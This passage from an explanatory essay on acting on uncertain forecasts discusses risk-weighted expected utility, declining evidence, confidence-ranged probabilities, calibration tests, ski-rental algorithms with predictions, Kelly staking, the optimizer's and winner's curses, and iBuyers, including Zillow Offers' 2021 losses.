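| Maximise expected utility | 44.45% | 1.82% | 0% | 53.73% |
| Risk-Averse Calibration | 30.94% | 0.68% | 0% | 68.38% |
| Guarantee for each action | 4.87% | 1.11% | 2.72% | 91.31% |

The new method cut critical errors from 3.99% under Risk-Averse Calibration to 0.35%. In a separate check on one rare action, its sets contained the true diagnosis 93% of the time, compared with 87% for the older method and a target of 95%.

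Zhu and colleagues argue that the new method isn't too cautious, because its sets contain 3.37 of the four diagnoses on average, compared with 3.25 before. But sets of either size rule out very little. When a set contains all four diagnoses, the max-min rule always selects testing, and the new method sends nine patients in ten for more tests, so a hospital would have to decide whether it could afford them.

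A better model might reduce the need to give up expected value for safety. With these utilities, quarantine is the best action on average whenever COVID-19 is more than 75% likely. The policy that maximised expected utility never selected quarantine, so the calibrated probability of COVID-19 can't have exceeded 75% for any of the 4,234 test images.

The method also needs a fixed list of actions, so a firm deciding how much to offer for a house would have to choose from a limited number of prices. It assumes that the action does not affect the true outcome, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for a patient's recovery. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) addresses this second restriction by building a separate prediction set for each action and choosing the action whose set has the best worst case.

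### Is it rational to care about risk itself?

Under expected utility theory, concave utility is the only reason to be risk-averse about money. This may leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but cares more about being sure of getting some coffee. Under the theory, both must have the same concave utility, even though they seem to have different reasons for their preference.

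Concave utility also does not easily explain caution about small stakes. The economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that if someone who maximises expected utility would, at every level of wealth, refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount. Similarly, a firm with a million in the bank that takes B to avoid losing 200 can hardly be doing so because its utility is concave.

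The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes to add a risk function, r, which describes how much an agent cares about what happens in better cases compared with worse ones. With outcomes ranked from worst to best, risk-weighted expected utility is

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) · (u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ) · (uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The agent starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p² and utility is equal to money, A is worth −200 + 0.81 × 300 = 43, so the agent prefers B even though she values every unit of money equally. Value at risk and conditional value at risk fit the same formula. At the 15% level, value at risk uses r(0.9) = 1 and gives A a score of 100, while conditional value at risk uses r(0.9) = 1/3 and gives A a score of −100.

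Buchak claims only that such preferences are permissible. As Ahmed notes in a review, *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she accepts that maximising expected utility is sufficient for rational preference. *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) objects that an agent who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't match her own estimates of what her options are worth. If the best estimate of A's value is its average of 70, the agent who takes B prefers the option she thinks is worth less. Buchak's supporters can reply that for a choice made only once, the average is just one summary of what might happen and has no special authority.

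Other critics try to explain the same preferences within expected utility theory by describing the outcomes more fully. Losing 200 after turning down a certain 50 may bring regret, which makes it worse than simply losing 200. It is hard to say when such a redescription is legitimate, since almost any choice fits the theory if the outcomes can be described freely. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak rejects Richard Pettigrew's claim that expected utility theory can capture the preferences she defends. She also answers Rachael Briggs, who argues that agents with these preferences lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Easwaran (2026) develops Buchak's theory further in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

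### Declining free evidence

Good's theorem, that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of a decision, doesn't extend to Buchak's agents. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, show this with a lottery of 100 tickets, adapted from a famous puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. The agent holds one ticket and has to choose between two prize schemes:

| Scheme | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
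|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Risky | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose again that r(p) = p² and utility equals money. The safe scheme is worth 1,000 and the risky one 0.99² × 1,000 + 0.10² × 1,000 = 990, so the agent chooses the safe one. Now someone offers to tell her, for free, whether her ticket is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, the schemes pay the same. If it is, the risky scheme is worth (10/11)² × 2,000 = 1,653 and she will switch to it. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to choosing the risky scheme, which she currently thinks is worse, so she should decline.

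Buchak's explanation is that evidence can mislead. If the agent looks and holds ticket 1, she switches and gets nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility, the possible benefit of free evidence always makes up for this risk, but it may not for an agent who gives more weight to bad outcomes.

Buchak suggested that declining evidence might serve an agent's practical goals but still be a failure in the pursuit of truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this defence doesn't work. In their example, an agent is 65% sure of a claim, and evidence will make her either 70% or 60% sure. They score her beliefs by how close they are to the truth and apply her attitude to risk to the scores. With r(p) = p² and a suitable scoring rule, her risk-weighted expected score is −0.470 if she looks at the evidence and −0.455 if she doesn't, so even an agent who cares only about accuracy should decline.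 They leave open whether this counts against Buchak's theory or shows that avoiding evidence can be reasonable.

Another reply is that the agent can make a plan and stick to it. If she resolves to keep the safe scheme whatever she learns, looking does her no harm, but she may have to act against the preference she has at the time.

The problem also arises outside philosophers' examples. A firm that judged the lottery by the average of the worst 50% of cases would at first choose the safe scheme, which scores 1,000 against 980 for the other. If it learned that its ticket was one of the first eleven, it would switch, because the other scheme would then score 1,636 against 1,000. It might turn down a free house inspection for the same reason.

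Such a firm can avoid the problem by fixing the reserve level t in Farzaneh and Simeone's formula in advance and minimising the expected shortfall below it. This is the same as maximising expected utility with a concave utility function that is flat above t, so Good's theorem applies again. In the lottery, t is 1,000. When the firm learns that it holds one of the first eleven tickets, the safe scheme has no shortfall and the risky one has an expected shortfall of 91, so the firm has no reason to switch.

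## What if the stated error cannot be trusted?

Forecasters work out error bars from past cases, so the error bars apply to new cases only if conditions stay the same. Suppose a firm can buy an asset for 100 and expects to resell it for 106, with a standard deviation of 5 measured over 10,000 sales. If the whole market falls by 8%, the expected resale price drops to 97.5, and the chance of losing money rises from 12% to about 70%. The error estimate from the 10,000 sales is very precise, but it applies only to the market before the fall. Buying many assets doesn't remove the risk, because the firm overvalues all of them.

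Simeone distinguishes changes in what is being predicted from changes in the evidence about it. For example, house prices may fall, or sellers may start writing more flattering listings, so that the same description goes with a worse house.

Experts may also disagree about whether conditions have changed. *Making confident decisions with model ensembles* describes 13 models of Atlantic hurricanes that one company combines into a forecast for insurers. Some of the models allow for a return to a quiet phase like that of the 1970s and 1980s. Others forecast more storms because they are based on the view that the quiet phase was caused by airborne particles, mainly from volcanoes, that cooled the sea, and that it won't return. The record is too short to settle the question. The standard database has about 300 storms. The British regulator expects insurers to go bust no more than once in 200 years,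 but they have at most 120 years of usable data.

### Is reliability a second quantity beside probability?

Two urns each hold 100 balls, and every ball is red or green. The first urn has 50 of each color, and nobody knows the mix in the second. Most people would rather bet $100 on red from the first urn than from the second, and they have the same preference when betting on green. If only the money matters, no probabilities can explain both preferences. Red would have to be more likely in the first urn than in the second, and so would green, but the two chances must add up to one in each urn. Weirich uses this version of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 puzzle in *Risk's Place in Decision Rules*.

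In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, Hill (2018) describes a doctor who thinks that each of two patients has a two-thirds chance of a disease that calls for invasive treatment. All the tests support that figure for one patient, but for the other the evidence conflicts and the figure is a best guess. Under expected utility theory, she should recommend the same treatment for both, but Hill thinks the doctor could reasonably be more cautious with the second.

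The philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed in 1982 that decision makers should take reliability into account separately. As Weirich explains it, their method has four steps:

1. List every assignment of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out.
2. Rank the assignments by reliability, meaning how much good evidence supports each one.
3. Discard those below a threshold. The threshold depends on how much risk the agent will take, in this decision, of discarding the correct assignment.
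4. Find each action's lowest expected utility among the remaining assignments, and choose the action for which it is highest.

An agent with no relevant information chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. If she has full information, only one probability assignment remains, and she maximizes expected utility as usual.

Statistics can sometimes supply the set of probabilities. Simeone gives a margin around an observed frequency that contains the true probability with a chance of at least 1 − δ. For a yes-or-no outcome seen in n past cases, it is

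margin = √[(2 ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The firm from the earlier example, which gains 10 on a good purchase and loses 30 on a bad one, needs a 75% chance of success. Suppose 85% of similar purchases turned out well. With 100 past purchases and δ at 5%, the margin is 15 percentage points. The lowest plausible chance is then 70%, so the cautious firm declines. With 1,000 past purchases, the margin is 5 points and the lowest plausible chance is 80%, so it buys. Simeone shows that the cautious estimate of average profit will be too high at most 5% of the time, whereas the plain average from past data is too high about half the time. But the margin covers only chance variation in the sample. If the market has changed, the firm has to use judgment to widen the range.

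### Matching confidence to the stakes

Gärdenfors and Sahlin had no formal account of how the threshold should depend on the decision, but Hill provides one in which a person has several ranges for a probability, each inside the next. She might think with low confidence that a contestant has a 42% chance of winning, with medium confidence that the chance is between 30% and 50%, and with high confidence that it is between 20% and 60%. The higher the stakes, the more confidence she needs in a belief before she relies on it, so the wider the range she should use. She can then apply a rule such as Gärdenfors and Sahlin's to that range.

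In Hill's account, how much confidence a decision maker demands at given stakes is a matter of taste, separate from her beliefs. Experts can therefore supply the ranges while policy makers decide how cautious to be. Climate scientists already report some findings in a similar way. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) cites an assessment of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. It gives 2.5 to 4°C as the likely range with high confidence, and warming below 5°C as very likely with only medium confidence.

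Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply the approach to a simplified insurance contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale in a given year. The price must cover the expected payout plus $5,000 for the cost of the capital the insurer must hold. Ten invented models give probabilities of a strike between 0.61% and 0.92%. The insurer ranks them by past performance and starts with the best one, which gives 0.70%. It then widens the range by adding the next best models in turn, and bases the price on the highest probability in the range.

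| Method | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the models | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |
| Low confidence (1 model) | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Medium confidence (5 models) | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence (9 models) | 0.91% | $5,910 |

The philosophers judge the stakes to be moderately high and settle on $5,760. Underwriters told them that they do inflate the average when they distrust it, because they have no better method. If 20 contracts share the cost of capital, the price is $970 with the average, $1,010 with medium confidence and $1,690 with the doubled average.

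The example shows that doubling the average is crude, but it doesn't show that $5,760 is correct. The price depends on where the insurer draws the lines between low, medium and high. If all the models share a mistake and the true chance is 1.5%, every price in the table is too low. The philosophers accept that when models are this unreliable, a cautious insurer needs a wider range than the models provide and may have little to guide it. They mention one remedy, which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses for some forecasts. It takes the range that covers the middle 90% of its models' results and gives it only a 66% chance of containing the truth, to allow for possibilities that none of the models simulates.

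### Can a firm average its doubts into one forecast?

A Bayesian would treat doubt about a forecast as more uncertainty to include in the probabilities. Suppose the house-buying firm's model gives a group of houses an 85% chance of being good purchases. The firm thinks there is a 20% chance that the market has changed, in which case only 50% of them are good. The weighted average chance is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 50% = 78%. This is above 75%, so a risk-neutral firm should buy, for an expected profit of 1.2 per house.

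Under Gärdenfors and Sahlin's rule, the decision depends on whether the changed-market scenario meets the reliability threshold. If the firm discards the scenario, each house is worth 4 on average and the firm buys. If the firm keeps it, the lowest expected profit is −10 and the firm declines. In Hill's approach, the firm might discard the scenario when buying one house and keep it when buying a thousand.

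Averaging can also make a firm more cautious as the stakes rise, provided it averages over the total result. If each house had an independent 78% chance of being good, the firm would have only about a 1% chance of losing money on 1,000 houses. But a change in the market would affect all the houses at once, so the firm has an 80% chance of gaining about 4,000 and a 20% chance of losing about 10,000. With capital of 12,000 and logarithmic utility, it should buy only about 360 of the houses.

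| Rule | One house | 1,000 houses in one market |
|---|---|---|
| Discard the changed market | Buy | Buy all |
| Keep it and choose the best worst case | Decline | Decline all |
| Average, risk-neutral | Buy | Buy all |
| Average, logarithmic utility | Buy | Buy about 360 |

The averaging firm's decision also depends on how likely the change is. If the chance is 2%, the firm would buy all 1,000 houses even with logarithmic utility, while a firm that kept the changed market in its set would still decline them all. The weakness of averaging is that someone has to estimate the 20%, though the estimate needn't be precise. For a single house, the firm only has to judge whether the chance of a changed market is above about 29%, the point at which the averaged chance of success falls to 75%.

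Hill objects that averaging removes the difference between the urns, since both end up with a 50% chance of red. Some economists therefore average over possible probabilities but give extra weight to the bad ones. Critics reply that such a person treats a 20% chance of a 50% chance differently from a 10% chance, which looks like a mistake in multiplication. Weirich suggests keeping expected utility and counting the risk of relying on poor information as part of the outcome, so that winning from the second urn is slightly worse than winning from the first. This suggestion has the same drawback as adding regret to the outcomes. The economist Howard Raiffa gave a more practical answer in 1961. A bettor who tosses a coin to choose her color has exactly a 50% chance of winning from the second urn, whatever is in it.

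In most business decisions, the firm knows something about its market, so rough weights are better than none. The worst-case rule is more useful as a check when nobody can defend even a rough weight and a mistake could ruin the firm.

### When only some calibration properties hold

A firm may know that a forecast is right on average in some respects without knowing that every stated probability is right. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, work out what a cautious firm should do with this knowledge. They describe it as a list of tests that the forecast passes:

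E[h(forecast) · (outcome − forecast)] = 0

Here h is a function that selects or weights forecasts. If h is 1 for every case, the forecasts pass the test when they have no overall bias. If h is 1 for forecasts above 75% and 0 for the rest, they pass when the forecasts above 75% are right on average. Fully calibrated forecasts pass the test for every possible h. The decision maker works out each policy's lowest expected utility across all the true probabilities compatible with the tests, then chooses the policy for which this is highest.

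A forecast is decision calibrated if, for each action, the average forecast equals the average outcome among the cases where the forecast favors that action. In their main result, Kiyani and colleagues prove that acting on such a forecast as stated is the best policy in the worst case, even if many of the individual probabilities are wrong.

Suppose the firm considers two equally large groups of houses, rated 80% and 90%. Both ratings are above 75%, so the forecast favors buying all of them. The firm knows only that 85% of the houses in the two groups together are good purchases. If it buys them all, it earns an average of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 30 = 4 per house, however the good houses are divided between the groups. If it buys only those rated 90%, the true rates might turn out to be 70% for that group and 100% for the other. The firm would then lose an average of 1 per house offered, so being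 more selective than the forecast recommends worsens the result it can guarantee.

With weaker tests, the firm should rely less on individual forecasts. Suppose it has checked only that its forecasts between 70% and 90% average 79% and are right on average. The cautious policy is to treat every house in that range as having a 79% chance and buy it, even if its own forecast is 72%. If the firm knows only that the forecasts have no overall bias, it should ignore them and take the action that is best for the average house.

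Ordinary training can make a model pass some tests without extra work. If a model has a linear last layer and training has fully minimized its squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its forecasts. Kiyani and colleagues used this property to build a cautious policy for choosing levels of staffing or investment, with data sets on daily bicycle rentals and Californian house values. They compared this policy with acting on the forecast as stated, first on ordinary test data and then on outcomes altered to hurt one of the policies as much as possible while keeping the errors uncorrelated with the forecasts.

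| Average utility | Bicycles, as stated | Bicycles, cautious | Houses, as stated | Houses, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Altered to hurt the stated-forecast policy | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |
| Altered to hurt the cautious policy | 0.402 | 0.410 | 0.160 | 0.164 |

Under ordinary conditions, caution reduced utility by 2% for bicycles and 4% for houses. Under the conditions that were worst for the usual policy, it increased utility by 5% and 7%, respectively. However, the altered data still passed the test, and data from a real change in the market might not. The theory also assumes a risk-neutral decision maker with a fixed list of actions.

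Decision calibration is much easier to check than full calibration. A firm that buys houses has to compare forecasts with results for only two groups, the houses it would buy based on the forecasts and the houses it would decline. For the second group, it needs the prices other buyers paid. It should repeat the check often, because a forecast that passed last year may fail after the market turns.

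### Forecasts of unknown quality

A firm with a new supplier may have no record of errors to check. Computer scientists study this situation with the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 100, and she doesn't know how many days she will ski. With perfect foresight, she would buy at once if she were going to ski more than 100 days and rent otherwise. Without a forecast, she can rent for 99 days and buy on the 100th, which never costs more than twice as much as the best choice. Companies face the same problem when deciding whether to rent cloud servers or buy their own.

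*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, updated from a 2018 paper) gives the skier a forecast but no information about its quality. If she trusts it, she overspends by at most the forecast's error in days. That is fine for small errors, but if the forecast is 50 days and she skis for 1,000, she pays 1,000 instead of 100.

Their solution uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower number means more trust. If the forecast is at least 100 days, she buys at the start of day 100λ. If it is shorter, she waits until day 100/λ. With λ at 0.5, these are days 50 and 200. If the forecast is long and correct, she pays 49 in rent and 100 for the skis, or 1.49 times the best cost. If the forecast is long but she stops skiing after day 50, she has paid 2.98 times the 50 that renting would have cost. If the forecast is short but she skis all year,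 she pays 299 instead of 100.

| λ | Highest cost if the forecast is right | Highest cost if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × best | 2 × best |
| 0.5 | 1.5 × best | 3 × best |
| 0.2 | 1.2 × best | 6 × best |
| 0.1 | 1.1 × best | 11 × best |

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) and other papers proved that no fixed rule can improve on this trade-off. A skier who picks her buying day at random, using suitable probabilities, can do better on average, keeping the limit of 3 for a wrong forecast and lowering the limit for a correct one from 1.5 to about 1.22.

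The guarantees don't tell her which λ to choose. If she faces the problem every season, she can learn a good value from experience, as *Learning Predictions for Algorithms with Predictions* (2022) shows. A forecast that states its own uncertainty can also replace the single λ with a different degree of trust for each case. Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, assume a calibrated probability v that the season will last more than 100 days. Their skier ignores the forecast and rents for 100 days unless v is above 80%. Above that, she rents for

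100 · √[(1 − v)/v]

days before buying, which is 33 days when v is 90% and 10 days when it is 99%. Her cost is on average at most 1.8 times the best. At 80% the formula gives 50 days, so a λ of 0.5 amounts to treating every forecast of a long season as 80% certain.

If the probabilities may be off by up to 5 percentage points, the cutoff rises to 83%, and at a v of 90% the skier rents for 40 days instead of 33. If they may be off by a third or more, she ignores them. Shen and colleagues also show that calibrated probabilities can be more useful than prediction sets when outcomes vary widely. If a long season is 80% likely, a set with 95% coverage has to include both long and short seasons, so the skier learns nothing from it.

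The 80% cutoff is high because the skier knows only one probability and protects herself against every pattern of season lengths that fits it. Suppose she knows that 70% of seasons last 500 days and the rest last 90. Buying at once costs 100, while renting for 100 days before buying costs 167 on average. She should therefore use the whole distribution if she can trust it. *Learning-Augmented Ski Rental with Discrete Distributions* (Kang, Park and Fan, 2025) does this with a Bayesian method that updates the probability of every possible season length. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) covers the harder case where she has a whole distribution but doesn't know how good it is.

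Even when the forecast is a single number, the buying rule can be improved without giving up the guarantees. *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) adapts the buying day to the particular forecast. In simulations with seasons of up to 1,000 days, this consistently beat the 2018 rule with λ set to 0.5.

### Acting in part

The skier has to buy or not buy, but many decision makers can choose how much to stake. In 1956, the physicist John Kelly worked out the stake that makes a bettor's wealth grow fastest over many bets. At even odds, with a chance p of winning and a fraction f of wealth on each bet, the average growth rate is

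g = p · ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) · ln(1 − f)

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. A bettor who thinks she has a 60% chance should therefore stake 20% of her wealth. This is the same as maximizing logarithmic utility, which is how the firm in the earlier example arrived at 360 houses. The table shows the growth per bet if her estimate of 60% is wrong.

| True chance of winning | Full stake (20%) | Half stake (10%) |
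|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 55% | about 0% | 0.5% |
| 50% | −2.0% | −0.5% |

If she is right, halving the stake reduces her growth rate by a quarter. If the true chance is 55%, the full stake gains her nothing, even though every bet is in her favor. After 500 bets, she would typically have 7% less than she started with. With half the stake, she would typically have about 12 times her starting wealth.

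Halving the stake has the same effect as shrinking the estimate halfway to 50%, because half the stake is the best stake for a 55% chance. Doubt about the chance isn't enough to justify a smaller stake. If the true chance is equally likely to be 55% or 65%, the best constant stake is still 20%, because the average growth rate depends only on the average chance. A bettor should stake less if she suspects that her estimates are too optimistic, or if she will accept slower growth for smaller swings in her wealth.

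Investors face a similar choice when they divide their money among many assets. The standard method calculates the best portfolio from estimates of each asset's average return and of how the returns vary together. For 25 assets, it needs 25 averages, 25 variances and 300 correlations, and small errors in these estimates can lead to extreme allocations. In 2009, the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 such methods with putting an equal share into each asset. Across seven data sets, none of the 14 consistently beat equal shares on new data. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50.

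Later researchers disputed how far this counts against optimization. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that the problem was estimating average returns from short samples, often five or ten years. With longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions about returns, their optimized portfolios did better than equal shares. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek argued in 2012 that the original tests had focused on portfolios with extreme bets and heavy trading. They found that optimization often did better than equal shares before trading costs, and that methods designed to trade less did better even after those costs.

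In 2011, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou tried a compromise, putting part of the money into an optimized portfolio and splitting the rest equally among the assets. The more data they had to support the optimized portfolio, the more they put into it. In most of their tests, the mixture did better than an equal split alone.

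## Why do the predictions that get acted on do worse than average?

A firm can measure its model's errors correctly over thousands of cases and still lose money, because the cases it acts on aren't a random sample. The firm picks the options that look best, and an option may look best because it is good or because the model has overestimated it.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a firm is choosing among ten projects that are all really worth 0. Its estimates have errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 10. The project with the highest estimate will appear to be worth 15.4 on average. The firm picks it and earns nothing, although none of the estimates was biased.

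Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. A manager who compares results with forecasts may therefore blame her analysts for a bias they don't have.

The disappointment grows with the number of options. In the example, the best-looking project appears to be worth 8.5 when the firm chooses among 3 worthless projects, 25 when it chooses among 100 and 32 when it chooses among 1,000. Smith and Winkler found in simulations, whose figures they revised in a 2007 correction, that the disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. If one project is far better than the rest, the firm will pick it whatever the errors are, and the estimate of its value will be right on average.

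A firm that picks the option with the highest estimate also tends to pick one it knows little about. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 5 for five of the worthless projects and 20 for the other five. About nine times in ten, the highest estimate will belong to one of the second five.

The firm can correct for this by shrinking each estimate toward the average before choosing. Suppose the true values of the ten projects vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 10, the same as the errors. The project with the highest estimate then appears to be worth 21.8 on average. The right correction in this case is to halve each estimate, which gives 10.9, the project's actual average value. The firm should still pick this project, since one chosen at random would be worth 0 on average.

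Corrected estimates don't suffer from the curse because each one is the expected value of its project given all the evidence. Let v* be the true value of the project with the highest corrected estimate. Then

E[v*] = E[ E[v* | all the estimates] ] = E[corrected estimate of the chosen project]

so on average the firm gets what it expects. When some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change the choice. An estimate of 30 with an error of 30 gets a weight of 0.1 and shrinks to 3. An estimate of 12 with an error of 5 gets a weight of 0.8 and shrinks to 9.6, so the firm should prefer it.

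To apply the correction, the firm needs the variance of the true values, which it can estimate by subtracting the variance of the errors from the variance of the estimates. If the estimates have a variance of 200 and the errors account for 100, the true values account for the rest. If the estimates have a variance of only 100, the projects are probably all worth about the same and the firm should ignore the ranking. Ten projects give only a rough figure for this variance. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A second team independently applied it to the same problem and published a year after Smith and Winkler, according to a team member's blog post, also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

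### When the seller knows more

The correction assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to which options are available. That assumption fails when the firm is buying from someone who can refuse, a problem economists call adverse selection. An owner who knows that her house has a damp cellar will accept an offer from a firm that doesn't know, while an owner whose house is better than the firm thinks will turn the offer down.

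In the extreme case, the seller knows exactly what her house is worth and has no reason to hurry. She sells only if the offer is at least the true value, so the firm can never make a profit. If it lowers its offers, it just buys fewer houses. To make money, it needs sellers who will accept less than their house is worth, usually because they want a quick and certain sale.

In this invented example, every seller will accept up to $20,000 less than the house is worth in exchange for a quick sale. The firm's estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20,000. The firm offers its estimate minus a safety margin. The profits below are before the costs of repairing, holding and reselling the house.

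| Safety margin | Offers accepted | Average overestimate on the houses bought | Average profit per house | Profit per 100 offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 84% | $5,800 | −$5,800 | −$484,000 |
| $20,000 | 50% | $16,000 | $4,000 | $202,000 |
| $30,000 | 31% | $22,800 | $7,200 | $221,000 |
| $40,000 | 16% | $30,500 | $9,500 | $151,000 |
| $60,000 | 2% | $47,500 | $12,500 | $29,000 |

The model's average error over all houses is zero in every row. But when the firm doubles its margin from $20,000 to $40,000, its profit per house rises by only $5,500, because the sellers who still accept are those whose houses it overestimated the most. Beyond a margin of about $30,000, the loss of sales outweighs the extra profit on each house.

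Competition between buyers makes the problem worse. A seller with offers from three firms takes the highest. If all three firms have unbiased models with an error of $20,000, the highest estimate is about $17,000 too high on average. This is the optimizer's curse, but with the seller making the choice, and auction economists call it the winner's curse.

Shrinking the estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the seller's acceptance is evidence that the estimate is too high. The firm needs to know the expected value of a house given both its estimate and the fact that the seller accepted.

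### How iBuyers choose houses

Several American companies, known in the industry as iBuyers, buy homes at prices set largely by algorithms and then resell them. An owner enters some details online and receives a cash offer within hours. Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied the transactions of four iBuyers: Opendoor, Offerpad, RedfinNow and Zillow Offers. In Phoenix, Arizona, iBuyers' share of home sales rose from less than 1% in 2015 to about 6% in 2018.

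iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for homes with the same recorded features, in the same zip code and at the same time. The average seller gave up about $9,000 this way, and paid fees similar to or slightly higher than an estate agent's. In return, she avoided a wait of about 90 days for the average listed home to sell. The companies resold about half of their homes within three months and three quarters within six. They earned a spread of about 5% between the buying and selling prices, and upkeep and interest have to come out of that.

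A standard pricing formula based on a home's recorded features, location and date explained over 80% of the variation in iBuyer transaction prices, compared with 68% for other transactions. Buchak and colleagues infer that other buyers use information the algorithms lack, such as the view or the state of the neighbors' house. Part of the gap may arise because iBuyers choose homes that are easy to price. They bought none of the homes in the hardest-to-price quarter, even in cities where they were active, and earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price homes they did buy.

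iBuyers also avoided homes with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. This is a little surprising, since the owners of such homes should be the keenest to find a quick buyer. Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market to find out why. In the model, owners sometimes need to move and can either list their home and wait or sell to an iBuyer at once. The iBuyer prices homes quickly but can't observe everything about them, and it has to maintain each empty house until it finds a buyer. They set the model's parameters to match iBuyers' actual market share, discounts and selling times. They then checked the model against how prices and selling speeds had changed when iBuyers entered a market, and it fit well.

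In the model, a home that is slow to sell costs more to hold, so the iBuyer has to offer less for it. The lower offer drives away owners whose homes are better than they look, which raises the share of bad homes among the rest. Low liquidity therefore reduces profits directly and worsens adverse selection.

The researchers then changed one feature of the model at a time. When iBuyers could judge homes only by their basic features, their market share fell from roughly 5% to just above 1%. When they priced homes perfectly but slowly, their share fell almost to zero, because nearly all their customers are in a hurry. With perfect technology, their share rose only to 20%. Better forecasts would help iBuyers, but most owners would still have no reason to accept a discount. If iBuyers could rent out homes while waiting for a buyer, their share would nearly triple.

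The model also predicts trouble for iBuyers when houses sell unusually fast, because owners of good homes can then find a buyer quickly by themselves. The sellers who still accept an iBuyer's discounted offer mostly have bad homes.

### The end of Zillow Offers

Zillow started its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, in 2018, using its experience of estimating home values. It was expanding the business in the summer of 2021, when American homes were selling extremely fast. On November 2, 2021, it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. The table gives the figures that Zillow and its larger rival Opendoor reported to investors.

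| 2021 | Zillow Offers | Opendoor |
|---|---|---|
| Homes bought, second quarter | 3,805 | 8,494 |
| Homes bought, third quarter | 9,680 | 15,181 |
| Homes sold, third quarter | 3,032 | 5,988 |
| Homes held at the end of September | 9,790 | 17,164 |

Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in the third quarter of 2021, saying it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had already agreed to buy. The home-buying business lost $881 million before tax that year. Zillow said it closed the business because home prices had proved far harder to forecast than it had expected, and because a larger business would make its earnings and balance sheet too volatile.

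Forecast error was part of the problem. This kind of home buyer has to predict what a home will sell for months later, after repairs, which is harder than estimating its value today. National house prices kept rising that autumn, but more slowly than in the spring, so a model that expected the spring's pace to continue would have bid too much for homes across the country.

Rapid expansion multiplied the cost of the error. The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home Zillow held. Accounting rules require a firm to write down homes worth less than they cost but don't let it write up the others, so this figure isn't the average forecast error. If Zillow had bought only as many homes in the third quarter as in the second, it would have held about 3,900, and the same write-down per home would have totaled about $120 million. At its third-quarter sales pace, Zillow would have needed almost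 ten months to sell the homes it held. In October it had stopped signing new contracts for the rest of the year because it couldn't renovate homes fast enough.

Opendoor expanded quickly in the same months and had a similar backlog but no comparable write-down, so growth alone didn't make a loss of this size inevitable. Zillow may have had a worse forecast, or it may have chosen to bid more. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that managers had raised offers above the algorithm's figures to catch up with Opendoor. Zillow may also have been too pessimistic about the homes it still held, since it told investors in February 2022 that it was selling them faster and on better terms than it had projected.

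A forecast that is too high across the whole market also tends to speed up expansion. In the invented example, a firm with a $20,000 margin buys from 50% of the sellers it makes offers to and earns $4,000 per house. If all its estimates become $15,000 too high, 77% of sellers accept and it loses $2,800 per house. If they are $15,000 too low, only 23% accept and it earns $8,400 per house. If the firm spends half its time in each situation, its estimates are right on average, but it buys over three times as many houses when they are too high, and its profit disappears. A firm should therefore check its prices when the number of sellers who accept suddenly rises, even if it has been trying to grow. Zillow's accounts don't show how much of its loss came from sellers who knew something about their own house and how much from a mistake about the whole market.

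### Can a safety margin be too wide?

In 2022, mortgage rates rose sharply and the housing market slowed. Opendoor lost $928 million in the third quarter of that year, including a $573 million write-down on its homes. It responded by making lower offers relative to its estimates, as the rule "act only when the risk of error is low" seems to recommend.

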